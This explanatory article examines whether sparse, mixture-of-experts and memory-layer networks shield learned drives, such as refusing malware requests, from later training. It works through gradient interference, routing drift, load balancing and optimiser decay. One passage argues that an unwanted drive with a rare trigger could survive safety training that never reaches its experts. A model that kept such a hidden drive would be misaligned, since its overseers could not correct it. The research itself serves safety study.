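# Do sparse and modular neural networks protect learned behaviours from later training?

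## Learned behaviours, training updates and sparse architectures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, whose values come from training on examples. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on smaller collections of conversations and tasks, and then often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts receive a numerical reward. Each stage adjusts weights that earlier stages have already set, so a habit from an early stage, such as declining to help with a weapon, may weaken during an unrelated later stage. Sparse and modular networks, in which each input uses only some of the weights, might prevent such losses, but they might equally make an unwelcome habit hard to remove.

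### How one update reaches other inputs

Training requires a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network's output is far from the wanted one. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An update is one change to the weights, a small step against the gradient:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Practical optimisers also rescale the steps and average them over time. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data.

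The rule uses only the current batch, but the resulting update can also change the outputs for other inputs. Suppose a single layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. An update on x with learning rate η changes W by −η g xᵀ. This changes the output for any other input x′ by −η g (x · x′), where x · x′ measures the overlap between the two inputs. If x = (1, 1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1, 1), the output for x′ moves half as far as the output for x, even though the update used only x. The output stays the same only for inputs that have no overlap with x, such as (0, 0, 1).

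Deep networks behave in a similar way, with a more complicated overlap. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the influence of one training example on the prediction for another into three factors. For small steps,

change in log-probabilities at x′ ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gap between the prediction and the target y on the training example. A comes from turning the network's raw scores into probabilities. K multiplies the gradients of the raw scores on the two inputs, so it is large when both depend on the same weights in similar ways, which can happen even when the inputs are about different subjects.

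*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies this decomposition only to the first token of a reply (a token is a word or piece of a word). It does so because of an earlier finding that the first token largely determines whether the rest of the reply will be safe. A small change in probability at that position may therefore be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

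### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989, and French (1999) recounts their best-known experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on 17 facts involving the number two. Accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five trials of the new training, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget, but gradually.

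McCloskey and Cohen attributed forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also allows neural networks to generalise. French attributed it to overlap between internal representations and proposed making activity sparse, so that each pattern uses few units and new patterns disturb old ones less. This worked as long as there were not too many patterns, but the networks generalised less well to new examples. Interest in sparse architectures and concern about their drawbacks therefore both have a long history.

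French also reports that a network which fails every test on old material can sometimes relearn it very quickly, which suggests that much of the old learning was still in the weights. A failed test is therefore poor evidence that training has erased a behaviour, although later work found that networks do not always retain this much.

The amount of change in the weights does not determine how much a network forgets. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) compares updates from a new task with random changes to the weights. The random changes caused negligible forgetting. Updates from the new task tended to line up with the directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply, and this alignment increased forgetting by a factor of about a thousand. Some researchers report update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves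 unchanged at a stated numerical precision. (Precision matters because a change of 0.001 to a weight of 1 is lost to rounding in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format.) On this evidence, high update sparsity would be reassuring only if the old behaviour was insensitive to the few weights that changed.

### Drives

The behaviours that matter most for AI safety are very different from addition facts. They are drives, which are learned tendencies, active in certain situations, that steer a model's outputs or actions toward some result. The fullest account of how drives form is shard theory, set out in 2022 by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who call them "shards". Pope and Turner began with people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward centre. The thoughts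 that led to that moment, such as deciding to spend time with the friend, then grow stronger and generalise.

The same account applies to a network in reinforcement learning. When an action in some situation leads to reward, the update strengthens the internal computations that pushed the model toward that action. Udell and Noosphere89 describe shards as context-dependent computations that steer behaviour, and conclude that a reinforced shard becomes more likely to trigger when the network next receives similar inputs.

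*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* stresses that a shard is defined as computations that were useful for getting reward in the past, and these may persist after the reward stops. If developers replaced the reward function with one that never gives reward, some training algorithms would stop changing the model, which would go on acting as before. The essay also sets out a stronger claim, that shards are inactive most of the time and largely independent of one another. Its author is undecided about this claim and would prefer that researchers check it by looking inside trained networks.

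Even if that claim is right, it covers only when a computation runs, not where its weights are. A drive that is active on one input in ten thousand may use weights that help process all ten thousand. The argument that sparsity protects a learned behaviour requires both its activity and its weights to be separate from those of other computations.

Pope and Turner hope to give an AI good values by choosing what gets rewarded and when, so the good drives that form early need to survive later training. Their critics doubt that early drives last, but their reasons have more to do with competition between drives than with training updates. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, an online discussion from March 2026, one participant accepts the theory as a fair description of current language models but expects more intelligent and reflective systems to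 become maximisers of some goal by default. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* makes a milder objection, that an agent that plans well might unlearn its older heuristics once they stop helping. Ordinary training updates could also wear away a drive that has no rival, and a network's architecture may affect whether this happens.

### Four architectures

Most language models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Much of the variation between sparse designs is in the feed-forward network.

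In a dense model every weight takes part in processing every input. A simple dense feed-forward layer computes

output = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Any token can produce a gradient for both matrices.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of these layers with many parallel subnetworks, the experts, and uses only a few for each token. A small learned component, the router, gives expert i a score sᵢ for the current token vector u. The k experts with the highest scores run and the others do not. In the form that *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives for the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the layer computes

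gᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ is among the k highest scores, otherwise 0

output = u + Σ shared experts(u) + Σ gᵢ · expertᵢ(u)

An expert with gᵢ = 0 receives no gradient from that token. Shared experts run for every token and are meant to hold common knowledge so that each routed expert doesn't have to store its own copy. They are optional, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has none, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

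Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token, and each of its 48 layers routes a token to 8 of 128 experts (*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, 2026). *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists larger pools of 256 routed experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. The trend toward many small experts goes back to *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which argues that they allow more combinations. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. That flexibility helps performance, but it also means that a behaviour could depend on a combination of experts rather than on any single one.

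MoE models are less compartmentalised than their headline figures suggest. Based on the parameter counts in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), routed experts hold about 93% of the weights in the paper's 31.7-billion-parameter model. However, each token uses only 6 of the 128 routed experts in each of 23 layers, which amounts to about 1.4 billion of the 3.3 billion active parameters. The other 58% of the active weights, and so most of the computation on any given token, belong to components that every token passes through, including attention, normalisation, the output projection and the always-active experts. The embeddings that turn tokens into vectors are also shared, but this count of active weights omits them.

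Routers also have to be kept from favouring a few experts. If a few experts receive most of the tokens, they improve fastest and then receive still more, a failure known as routing collapse. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra training term that penalises uneven use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a lighter method, in which the training system adjusts a bias for each expert to even out the load. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and a small balancing loss remains to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. With either method, the choice of expert depends partly on balancing the load, which gives some reason to doubt that experts correspond neatly to subjects or behaviours.

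An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the commonest kind, a weight matrix W stays fixed and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A:

output = (W + BA) · x

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W and a rank of 16, the adapter matrices B and A together have 131,072 entries, compared with nearly 16.8 million in W. But while the adapter is attached, their product BA acts on every input that passes through the layer, so the model's behaviour can change even though the base weights stay fixed.

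Memory layers take sparsity furthest. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replace one feed-forward layer with a very large trainable table of keys and values. The layer turns the token vector into a query q(x), finds the k keys that match it best, and averages their values:

weights = softmax(K_top · q(x)), output = weights · V_top

The softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, and a gating step then adjusts the result. In Lin and colleagues' main experiments, the table has a million entries and each lookup retrieves 32. By their count, the layer uses 32,768 value parameters per token, compared with 50 million in the original layer. They note that a memory layer can be thought of as an MoE layer with a huge number of tiny experts.

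Separation might also arise without any such design. Structural modularity means dense connections within groups of units and sparse connections between them. Functional modularity means that different parts do different jobs, so that changing or removing one part doesn't harm the others. A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular, so researchers have to measure the two separately. Superposition, the storage of many unrelated features in the same units or, by extension, in the same expert, works against both kinds of modularity.

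### Three kinds of later training

Whether a learned behaviour survives later training depends heavily on what that training is. For a model that has learned to refuse requests for malware, fine-tuning on recipes is unrelated training if processing the recipes makes little use of whatever produces the refusals. In Ren's terms, K is small, and any damage to the refusals is incidental.

Overlapping training has some other purpose but uses some of the same parts of the network as the learned behaviour. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examines a likely case, in which training on reasoning tasks makes models do worse on safety tests, and looks for representations that link the two. Overlapping training is hard to distinguish from unrelated training in advance, because the difference depends on the network's internals, and a dataset's subject matter is only a rough guide to them.

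Targeted training is meant to change the behaviour itself, as when developers penalise or reward refusals. Insulation is a separate matter. It is the degree to which training on other inputs leaves a behaviour's outputs unchanged. Developers would presumably want a good drive to be strongly insulated, but they would also want to be able to correct it deliberately. An architecture could offer insulation without allowing deliberate correction, or the reverse.

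### What full insulation would require

It helps to split the network's computation on an old input into three steps. Earlier layers produce a signal, the weights that carry the behaviour transform it, and later layers turn the result into an output. The output is sure to stay the same if

- the behaviour's own weights stay put,
- the signals reaching those weights stay the same, and
- later layers read their output as before.

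These conditions are jointly sufficient but not strictly necessary, because two changes can cancel out. Ordinary training on other data does not ensure that they will.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to show several of these failures. It treats each feature, meaning a pattern the network has learned to detect, as a direction in a layer's activity that a simple readout can extract. If a new task never activates an old feature, the gradient on that feature is exactly zero and the feature stays where it was. The damage is greatest when the new task uses the feature in a conflicting way. In an intermediate case, the feature is active but irrelevant to the new task, so the training objective does not reward preserving it.

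Even the favourable case has exceptions. Weight decay shrinks a feature that receives no gradient, which breaks the first condition without any new data involving the behaviour. A feature can also remain intact while the readout drifts out of alignment with it. The model then performs as if the feature were gone, but realigning the readout restores performance. Masip and colleagues conjecture that depth makes these problems worse, because a feature in a late layer depends on every layer before it. Their experiments on the small model are consistent with this.

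An expert in an MoE model can fail in the same ways. Suppose that a drive's weights all sit in one expert and that the router never selects this expert during later training. Updates to attention in earlier layers can still alter the vectors that reach the router, and updates to the router can alter its scores. The result may be routing drift, in which training changes which experts receive the same input. The old expert would then be unchanged but no longer used. If the input still reaches it, its output is added to those of other experts and of attention, any of which may have grown strong enough to outweigh it. Unchanged weights therefore do not establish insulation, which can be shown only by testing the model's behaviour on the old inputs before and after training.

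## The view that sparse routing shelters what it does not use

An expert that no token selects receives no gradient, so training should leave what it has learned unchanged. This argument addresses the first condition for insulation, that a behaviour's own weights do not change. It has made sparse models popular in continual learning, the study of networks that learn a sequence of tasks without losing the earlier ones. In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such models still forget a good deal, but even they begin by accepting that sparse routing should confine updates to a few experts.

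### Local experts

The idea predates the transformer. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues observed that a single network trained on different subtasks at different times suffers strong interference, which slows learning and hurts generalisation. They proposed a set of expert networks and a gating network that controls how much each expert counts in each case. When the experts used for a case produce a wrong output, the weight changes are "localized to these experts (and the gating network)", so experts that handle quite different cases keep their weights.

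How well this worked depended on the error function. Earlier systems had compared the target d with a blend of the experts' outputs:

error = ‖d − Σ pᵢ oᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the output of expert i and pᵢ is its share of the blend. Each expert has to cancel whatever error the others leave, so a change in one alters what all the others should do. Jacobs and colleagues judged every expert separately instead:

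error = Σ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

The gradient for an expert's output is now proportional to that expert's share and does not depend directly on the other experts' weights. They noted that some indirect coupling remains, because a change in one expert can lead the gate to reassign cases. They obtained better results with a third version, which also accounts for how well each expert does relative to the others.

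Modern MoE layers have gone back to adding up the outputs of the selected experts, so experts that process a token together depend on one another again. However, top-k selection gives most experts a share of exactly zero, whereas the gate in the 1991 design gave every expert a positive share, however small.

Jacobs and colleagues tested their system on four vowels spoken by 75 people. A mixture of four experts needed an average of 1,124 passes through the data to reach the target error, compared with 2,209 for a conventional network of roughly equal size. Both classified 90% of the test cases correctly. Some experts concentrated on one pair of easily confused vowels and some on the other. All four vowels were present throughout training, so the experiment showed that separation speeds up learning but did not test whether it preserves old learning once the old examples are gone.

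### The interference formula

The modern argument rests on a short derivation. Let θ stand for all the weights, L for the loss on a new training batch, and S for a score that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of refusing a particular request for malware. A training step changes the weights by −η∇L. For a small step, the change in S is the gradient of S times the change in the weights:

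ΔS ≈ ∇S · Δθ = −η ∇S · ∇L

If the gradients of S and L point in similar directions, a training step that lowers L also weakens the behaviour. If they point in opposing directions, the step strengthens the behaviour, and if they are perpendicular, it has no first-order effect. *Distal Interference* (van Deventer and Bosman, 2024) derives the same relation for how training a network at one point changes its output at another, and Ren's factor K is a version of it for a language model's raw scores.

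The dot product is a sum over individual weights, so it can be split into blocks:

ΔS ≈ −η (C_shared + C_router + Σ Cᵢ)

Each C is the dot product of the two gradients over one block of weights, and Cᵢ covers expert i. If no token in the batch selects expert i, the loss does not depend on that expert's weights, so its part of ∇L is zero and Cᵢ = 0. Cᵢ is also zero if the behaviour's own inputs never select expert i, even if training changes that expert. An expert therefore contributes to interference only when both sets of inputs select it. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), which trains a single agent on many games and control problems, uses a similar split to bound the conflict between two tasks by the chance that they select the same expert.

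The zero also depends on how the training software handles selection. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) explains that the usual method passes gradients back only through the selected experts, but a "straight-through" variant ignores the selection on the backward pass and sends gradients to every expert's routing weights. With that variant, C_router includes experts that the batch never used.

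Batch size is a bigger difficulty. A batch may contain many thousands of tokens, and a single one is enough to make Cᵢ nonzero. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, a given expert would receive none of 100 tokens only about 0.2% of the time. Sparse routing therefore shelters refusals only if it is far from random and consistently sends recipes to experts that refusals don't need. Load balancing makes idle experts even rarer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of MoE language models, tracked expert loads at one layer during reinforcement learning. With the router frozen, only about 1% of the experts received less than a tenth of the average load. In training that broad, we can realistically hope only that an expert receives few conflicting tokens, because it will seldom receive none.

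### What exact zeros add

A small example shows how sparse and dense layers differ. Take a dense linear layer with one output, w · x, and a loss equal to half the squared error. The learning rate is 0.1. On the training input x the output is 0.5 too low, so the error is −0.5, and the overlap x · x′ between the training input and the behaviour's input is 0.4. The gradient of the loss is −0.5x and the gradient of the behaviour's output is x′, so one step moves that output by

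ΔS = −0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.02

If x has length 1 and training repeats the step until the error is gone, the total movement reaches 0.2. Suppose instead that the layer has two experts and the router sends x to one and x′ to the other. The step changes only the first expert, so the layer's contribution to ΔS is 0. As long as the routing does not change, it stays at 0 no matter how much the two inputs overlap or how long training continues.

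Training a dense layer on a new input also leaves its output for an old input unchanged when the two inputs have zero overlap. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) uses this by confining weight changes to directions perpendicular to the inputs of earlier tasks. If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔW · x_old = 0, the layer's output for x_old stays the same, even though every weight may have changed. A threshold sets how strictly the method enforces this, and a looser threshold allows more interference.

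But zeros of this kind are fragile, because they require positive and negative terms to cancel. Van Deventer and Bosman point out that limited numerical precision and optimisers that modify the update can both upset the balance. Suppose the gradient of S is (1, −1) and the gradient of L is (1, 1). Their dot product is zero, but an optimiser that doubles the first component of the update turns the product into 1. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), no rescaling of individual weights can make them interfere. Leaving aside weight decay and other indirect ways of changing an idle expert, sparsity gives exact and reliable protection from interference, which dense weights provide only by degrees.

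van Deventer and Bosman also show what complete separation would cost. They prove that if a model can learn at every input, and training at one point never affects distant points, its number of parameters must grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A lookup table with ten intervals per dimension needs 100 cells for two dimensions and 10 billion for ten. A layer with 128 experts can sort inputs only into coarse groups, and within each expert the ordinary dense arithmetic applies.

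Separation has another drawback even where it is practical. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) takes the dot product of the loss gradients for two examples and defines a positive result as transfer and a negative one as interference. Sharing fewer weights reduces the potential for both. If a model's habit of refusing malware requests were stored in a well-sheltered expert, it would be hard to damage by accident, but it would also gain little from later training on related dangers.

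### A theory of forgetting with many experts

The first-order formula describes a single step, but Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, analyse a whole sequence of tasks in a setting simple enough to solve. In each round, one of N tasks arrives at random with its own dataset. Each task has a true linear rule, with weights wₙ, and its data contain a distinctive signal that the router can learn to recognise. Each dataset has s examples with d features, and s is smaller than d, so many sets of weights would fit it exactly. The router sends the whole dataset to one of M experts. That expert moves from its current weights to the nearest ones that fit the new data exactly, and the other experts stay unchanged.

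They define forgetting after round t, written F_t, as an average over earlier rounds. For each one, it compares the weights of the expert that handled the task with the task's true weights, and records how much the squared distance has grown since. With a single expert, their expression for expected forgetting simplifies to

F_t = (D − B) × average over earlier rounds τ of (r^τ − r^t)

Here r = 1 − s/d, B is the average squared length of the true weights, and D is the average squared distance between the true weights of two randomly drawn tasks. The second factor is always positive, because r is less than 1 and t comes after τ. Forgetting therefore increases as tasks differ more, and if D is smaller than B, later training improves performance on earlier tasks. In the paper's simulations s = 6 and d = 10, which gives r = 0.4, so after the second round the second factor is 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24.

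With sufficiently more experts than tasks, there is an exploration period of about T₁ = M/η rounds, where η is the router's learning rate. During this period experts still receive a mixture of tasks, and the bound on forgetting has the same form as before, except that the exponents count only the rounds in which the relevant expert was trained. After T₁ every expert has settled on one task and its weights stop changing. From then on,

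F_t = F_T₁ × (T₁ − 1)/(t − 1)

which goes to zero as t grows. With ten experts and η = 0.5, exploration lasts 20 rounds, and by round 2,000 the average has fallen to about 1% of its value at round 20. The fall is less impressive than it looks, because the early damage never heals and the formula just averages it over a longer history. The solid result is that no new forgetting occurs once the experts have settled. Adding still more experts does not help, since it only prolongs the exploration.

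A language model surely has more behaviours than experts, a case Li and colleagues also cover. They assume that the tasks fall into groups of similar tasks and that there are enough experts for the groups. Each expert then keeps changing as new tasks from its group arrive, and some forgetting continues, in proportion to how much the tasks in the group differ. How much a drive was forgotten would therefore depend heavily on which other behaviours shared its experts.

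All of this requires the router to stop learning. One part of its training objective favours experts whose weights would change little, and another balances the load. Li and colleagues prove that if the router keeps being updated for long enough, its scores for all the experts converge, and it starts sending tasks to the wrong ones. This is probably because the first part of the objective vanishes once the experts have settled, leaving only the load balancing. Their algorithm therefore freezes the router when exploration is over.

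They also tried the algorithm on image classifiers. On six classes from CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 17.1% with one expert and 32.9% with ten, but only 9.1% with ten experts and a router that kept learning. On Tiny ImageNet the corresponding figures were 17.4%, 28.3% and 10.3%. On both datasets, ten experts with a router that kept learning did worse than a single expert.

Some developers of language models now also freeze their routers. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, froze them when adapting models to new kinds of text, citing the theory. *MiMo-V2.6* gives a different reason. When its developers let the router learn during reinforcement learning, the share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps. Restoring only the router's old weights restored the balance, so the router had drifted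 and the experts were intact. But freezing may matter less in ordinary pretraining. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, moved MoE language models from English web text to German or code and found them surprisingly robust, even with none of the old data mixed in.

### Where transformers depart from the theory

In the theory of Li and colleagues, each expert computes the whole answer from the raw input, and the experts share only the router. The expressions for forgetting therefore contain no term for attention or a transformer's other shared components.

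Chu and colleagues prove, in a small linear model, that training on one group of inputs causes no forgetting on the others if each group has its own attention as well as its own experts. If the groups share attention, all the forgetting comes from one shared matrix, which determines what information attention passes on. The forgetting increases with the overlap between the directions that the old and new groups read. The linear model takes the group labels as given, so routing errors cannot occur. In the full-size version, each token uses three of eight attention-and-expert "columns" in the first block and all eight in the last, and the model retained only modestly more than an ordinary MoE model. *Mixture-of-Transformers Learn Faster* (2025) also gives every expert its own attention, and proves that the experts specialise by class of task and that this reduces conflict between gradients.

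Routing is also easier in the theory than in a real transformer. The theory's router takes raw inputs that never change, whereas a transformer's routing can drift even with the router frozen, because earlier layers are still in training. The theory's router also receives one clearly marked task at a time rather than a stream of single tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the vector entering the router mixes information about subject, stance, word frequency and position, and that tokens with quite different mixtures go to the same expert.

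One response is to make the separate units smaller. *Little by Little* (2025) divides an adapter into pieces of rank one and sharpens the routing so that most of the learning signal goes to the best-matching pieces. Lin and colleagues update only the memory entries that new facts activate unusually strongly compared with pretraining data. With this method, a question-answering score fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained the whole model. Lin and colleagues choose what to update instead of relying on a router alone to keep old and new learning separate.

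### A drive that later training rarely activates

Suppose that a model has learned to refuse requests for malware and is later trained on recipes and mathematics. The view predicts that the experts behind the refusals will change little if the new material is routed to other experts. The rarity of malware requests does not guarantee this. A token in Qwen3-30B-A3B passes through 384 experts across all the layers, and a behaviour is fully protected in the expert layers only if later training avoids every expert that matters to it. Of two equally rare behaviours, one that relies on experts specialising in computer security should therefore last, while one that relies on the experts for polite conversation could wear away much as it would in a dense model.

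Rarity could even make a drive easier to overwrite. In Li and colleagues' theory, every task is equally likely to arrive in any round, so each expert's tasks keep arriving. If the situations that involve a drive vanish from training, its experts become underused, and any load balancing still running will tend to send them other tokens. Training on those tokens can overwrite the drive. The view's prediction is therefore most reliable when developers freeze both the router and the balancing mechanism.

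By the same reasoning, an unwanted drive with a rare trigger should survive safety training that never uses its experts, although training on the trigger itself would update those experts directly. These predictions extrapolate from experiments on vowels, regression problems, image classes and text prediction. A direct test would compare equally rare drives before and after the same later training. On this view, the drives that share the fewest experts with the new data should change the least.

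## The view that shared components let every update through

An idle expert is a small part of the network, and training still changes almost everything else. Training on recipes sends gradients to the router, attention and the other shared components, all of which the model also needs to refuse a malware request. Sceptics of sparse routing can therefore accept that Cᵢ is zero for the expert behind the refusals. They object that C_shared and C_router usually aren't zero, and that few experts stay idle for long.

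### A changed signal into an unchanged expert

A network with three weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies every input by a shared weight, a = 1, and sends the result to one of two experts, each a single weight. The expert that produces the learned behaviour has weight b = 2, and the other has weight c = 0.5. For an input of 1, the first expert outputs b × a = 2.

Later training uses only inputs that go to the other expert. The input is again 1, the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The output c × a is 0.5 too low, so one step gives

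change in a = −0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.025

change in c = −0.1 × (−0.5) × 1 = 0.05

The shared weight a is now 1.025, and the behaviour's output has risen from 2 to 2.05 although its expert did not change. In the interference formula, Cᵢ is zero for both experts, so the shared term, C_shared = −0.5, accounts for the whole change. If training continues until the new answer is right, a reaches about 1.20 and the behaviour's output about 2.40. If the target had been 0 instead of 1, the first step would have weakened the behaviour, lowering its output to 1.95.

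Nothing in this training pulls the output back to 2. If the batch included the behaviour's own inputs, the error on them would produce a correcting gradient. Without them, the expert can't adapt to the changing signals that reach it, so it can become increasingly out of date even if its weights never change. The same is true of a dense model.

### Small changes in routing scores

In the three-weight network, a 2.5% change in the shared weight changed the output by 2.5%. With top-k selection, a similarly small change can remove a behaviour entirely. For example, in a layer that selects one expert per token, the two highest scores for a malware request might be 1.02 for the refusal expert and 1.00 for another. If training lowers the first score by 0.03, the request goes to the other expert, the refusal expert contributes nothing, and the refusal behaviour vanishes at once rather than gradually.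 In a layer that selects eight experts, the damage is usually smaller because the expert that drops out tends to have one of the smallest shares of the output.

Close calls of this kind seem to be common. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that each update during reinforcement learning changed roughly 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base selected for the same response, or about 38 of the 384 selections for each token. Token probabilities fluctuated so much that an earlier training algorithm failed to converge unless the developers stored and reused the old choice of experts. They observed this on responses the model was learning from, so routing for unrelated text may well change less.

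A routing score is the dot product of a token's vector with a row of router weights, one row per expert. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, show that the language-modelling loss sends no gradient to the row of an unselected expert, so these rows begin with the same shelter as the experts themselves. The usual load-balancing loss removes it. For N experts, the loss is

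balancing loss = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i and Pᵢ is its average probability under a softmax over all the experts. Since the probabilities sum to one, each of them depends on every row, and every token changes every row. A recipe can therefore alter the refusal expert's score without ever going there.

Ahrac and colleagues compared two models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their balancing method. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows (1 means the same direction) was 0.57 to 0.63 with the balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with adjustable biases. More similar rows should make near-ties more frequent, although they did not test this in the comparison.

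Biases avoid the extra gradients but directly change which experts are selected. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 768 routed experts per layer and moved each bias by 0.001 per step. At that rate, the bias of an expert that receives too few tokens for 30 steps rises by 0.03. They also examined Kimi K3, a large open model, and found that in some layers the bias overrides the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens.

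Freezing the router and its biases stops all of this, but the router's inputs can still change. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained two MoE models to lose hazardous knowledge and tracked which experts the routers selected for the relevant text. Overlap with the original selections fell steadily. The selections shifted even when the routers were frozen, because updates to the experts in one layer changed the inputs to the next layer's router.

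Their reverse test is the most striking evidence for this view. Updating only the routers, with every expert's weights unchanged, cut Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects from 41.9% to 25.3%, about the level of guessing among four options. Accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%. The training deliberately raised the loss on the chosen text, so these figures are a poor guide to the harm from ordinary fine-tuning. They do show that a model can lose most of its usable knowledge with every expert intact.

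### Later layers that read the output differently

Even if the signal and the routing stay the same, the expert's output is only one term in a sum. Most transformers normalise that sum before each layer, which roughly means dividing the vector by its length. Suppose the refusal expert contributes 2 in one direction and everything else contributes 2 in a perpendicular direction. The vector's length is 2.83, and the normalised value in the refusal direction is 0.71. If later training doubles the other contributions to 4, this value falls to 0.45, although the expert still adds the same amount.

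Raising one token's score at the output also lowers the probability of the others. If the first token of a refusal has a score of 2 and the first token of a helpful answer has 1.5, their relative probabilities are 62% and 38%. Training on helpful answers might raise the second score to 2.1, which would reduce the refusal's share to 48% even if its own score stayed at 2.

Jin and colleagues describe an extreme case from pretraining. The weights of the experts in their models' lower layers shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their initial size, while the loss and the load balance looked healthy. Removing every routed expert from an affected layer barely changed the model's quality. They argue that later layers stopped depending on these experts early in training, which left the experts with almost no learning signal. Changing the optimiser's settings kept the weights at a normal size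 but did not improve performance on downstream tasks correspondingly. Those experts probably never held much of value, so the case is evidence that weights of normal size can go unused, but not that established behaviours disappear in this way.

### What the optimiser does to idle weights

A weight with a zero gradient can still move. Language-model training commonly uses AdamW, an optimiser whose rule appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, part of a widely used software library. Leaving aside a correction that matters only early in training, each step changes a weight w with gradient g as follows:

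w ← w − ηλw

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The top line applies weight decay with strength λ. The momentum m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. By default, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

If a weight has had a steady gradient for a long time and its expert then falls idle, its momentum shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the weight keeps moving by the equivalent of about nine ordinary steps in total. This effect is small and one-off, but weight decay continues for as long as training does. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, decay multiplies the weight by 0.99999 at each step, which shrinks it by about 9.5% over 10,000 steps.

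The expert's output can shrink by much more, because signals in a typical expert pass through several matrices. Ahrac and colleagues give the common form as

expert(x) = W_down · (σ(W_gate · x) ⊙ W_up · x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If all three matrices shrink by 9.5%, the output falls by about 26% wherever σ is roughly linear.

A long idle period also makes an expert more sensitive to the next gradient it receives. After thousands of zero gradients, v is almost zero. A single new gradient then gives m = 0.1g and √v ≈ 0.03|g|, so the first step is about three times the learning rate, whereas a steady gradient gives steps equal to the learning rate. Momentum continues the movement over later steps, so this one gradient moves the weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total. One stray batch could therefore disturb a rarely used expert considerably. Lin and colleagues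 noticed that step sizes, momentum and decay can interact with sparsity in unexpected ways, and switching to plain gradient steps reduced forgetting in their memory layers.

These effects reach an idle expert only if its gradient is zero rather than missing. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimisers perform the step when a gradient is zero, including decay and leftover momentum, but skip it when the gradient is missing. By default, a parameter's gradient counts as missing if it received none in the latest backward pass. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adam*, on which AdamW builds, only parameters with a gradient enter the update. The AdamW set-up in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) follows the same policy, although that paper uses AdamW mainly for embeddings, normalisation and other weights outside the experts.

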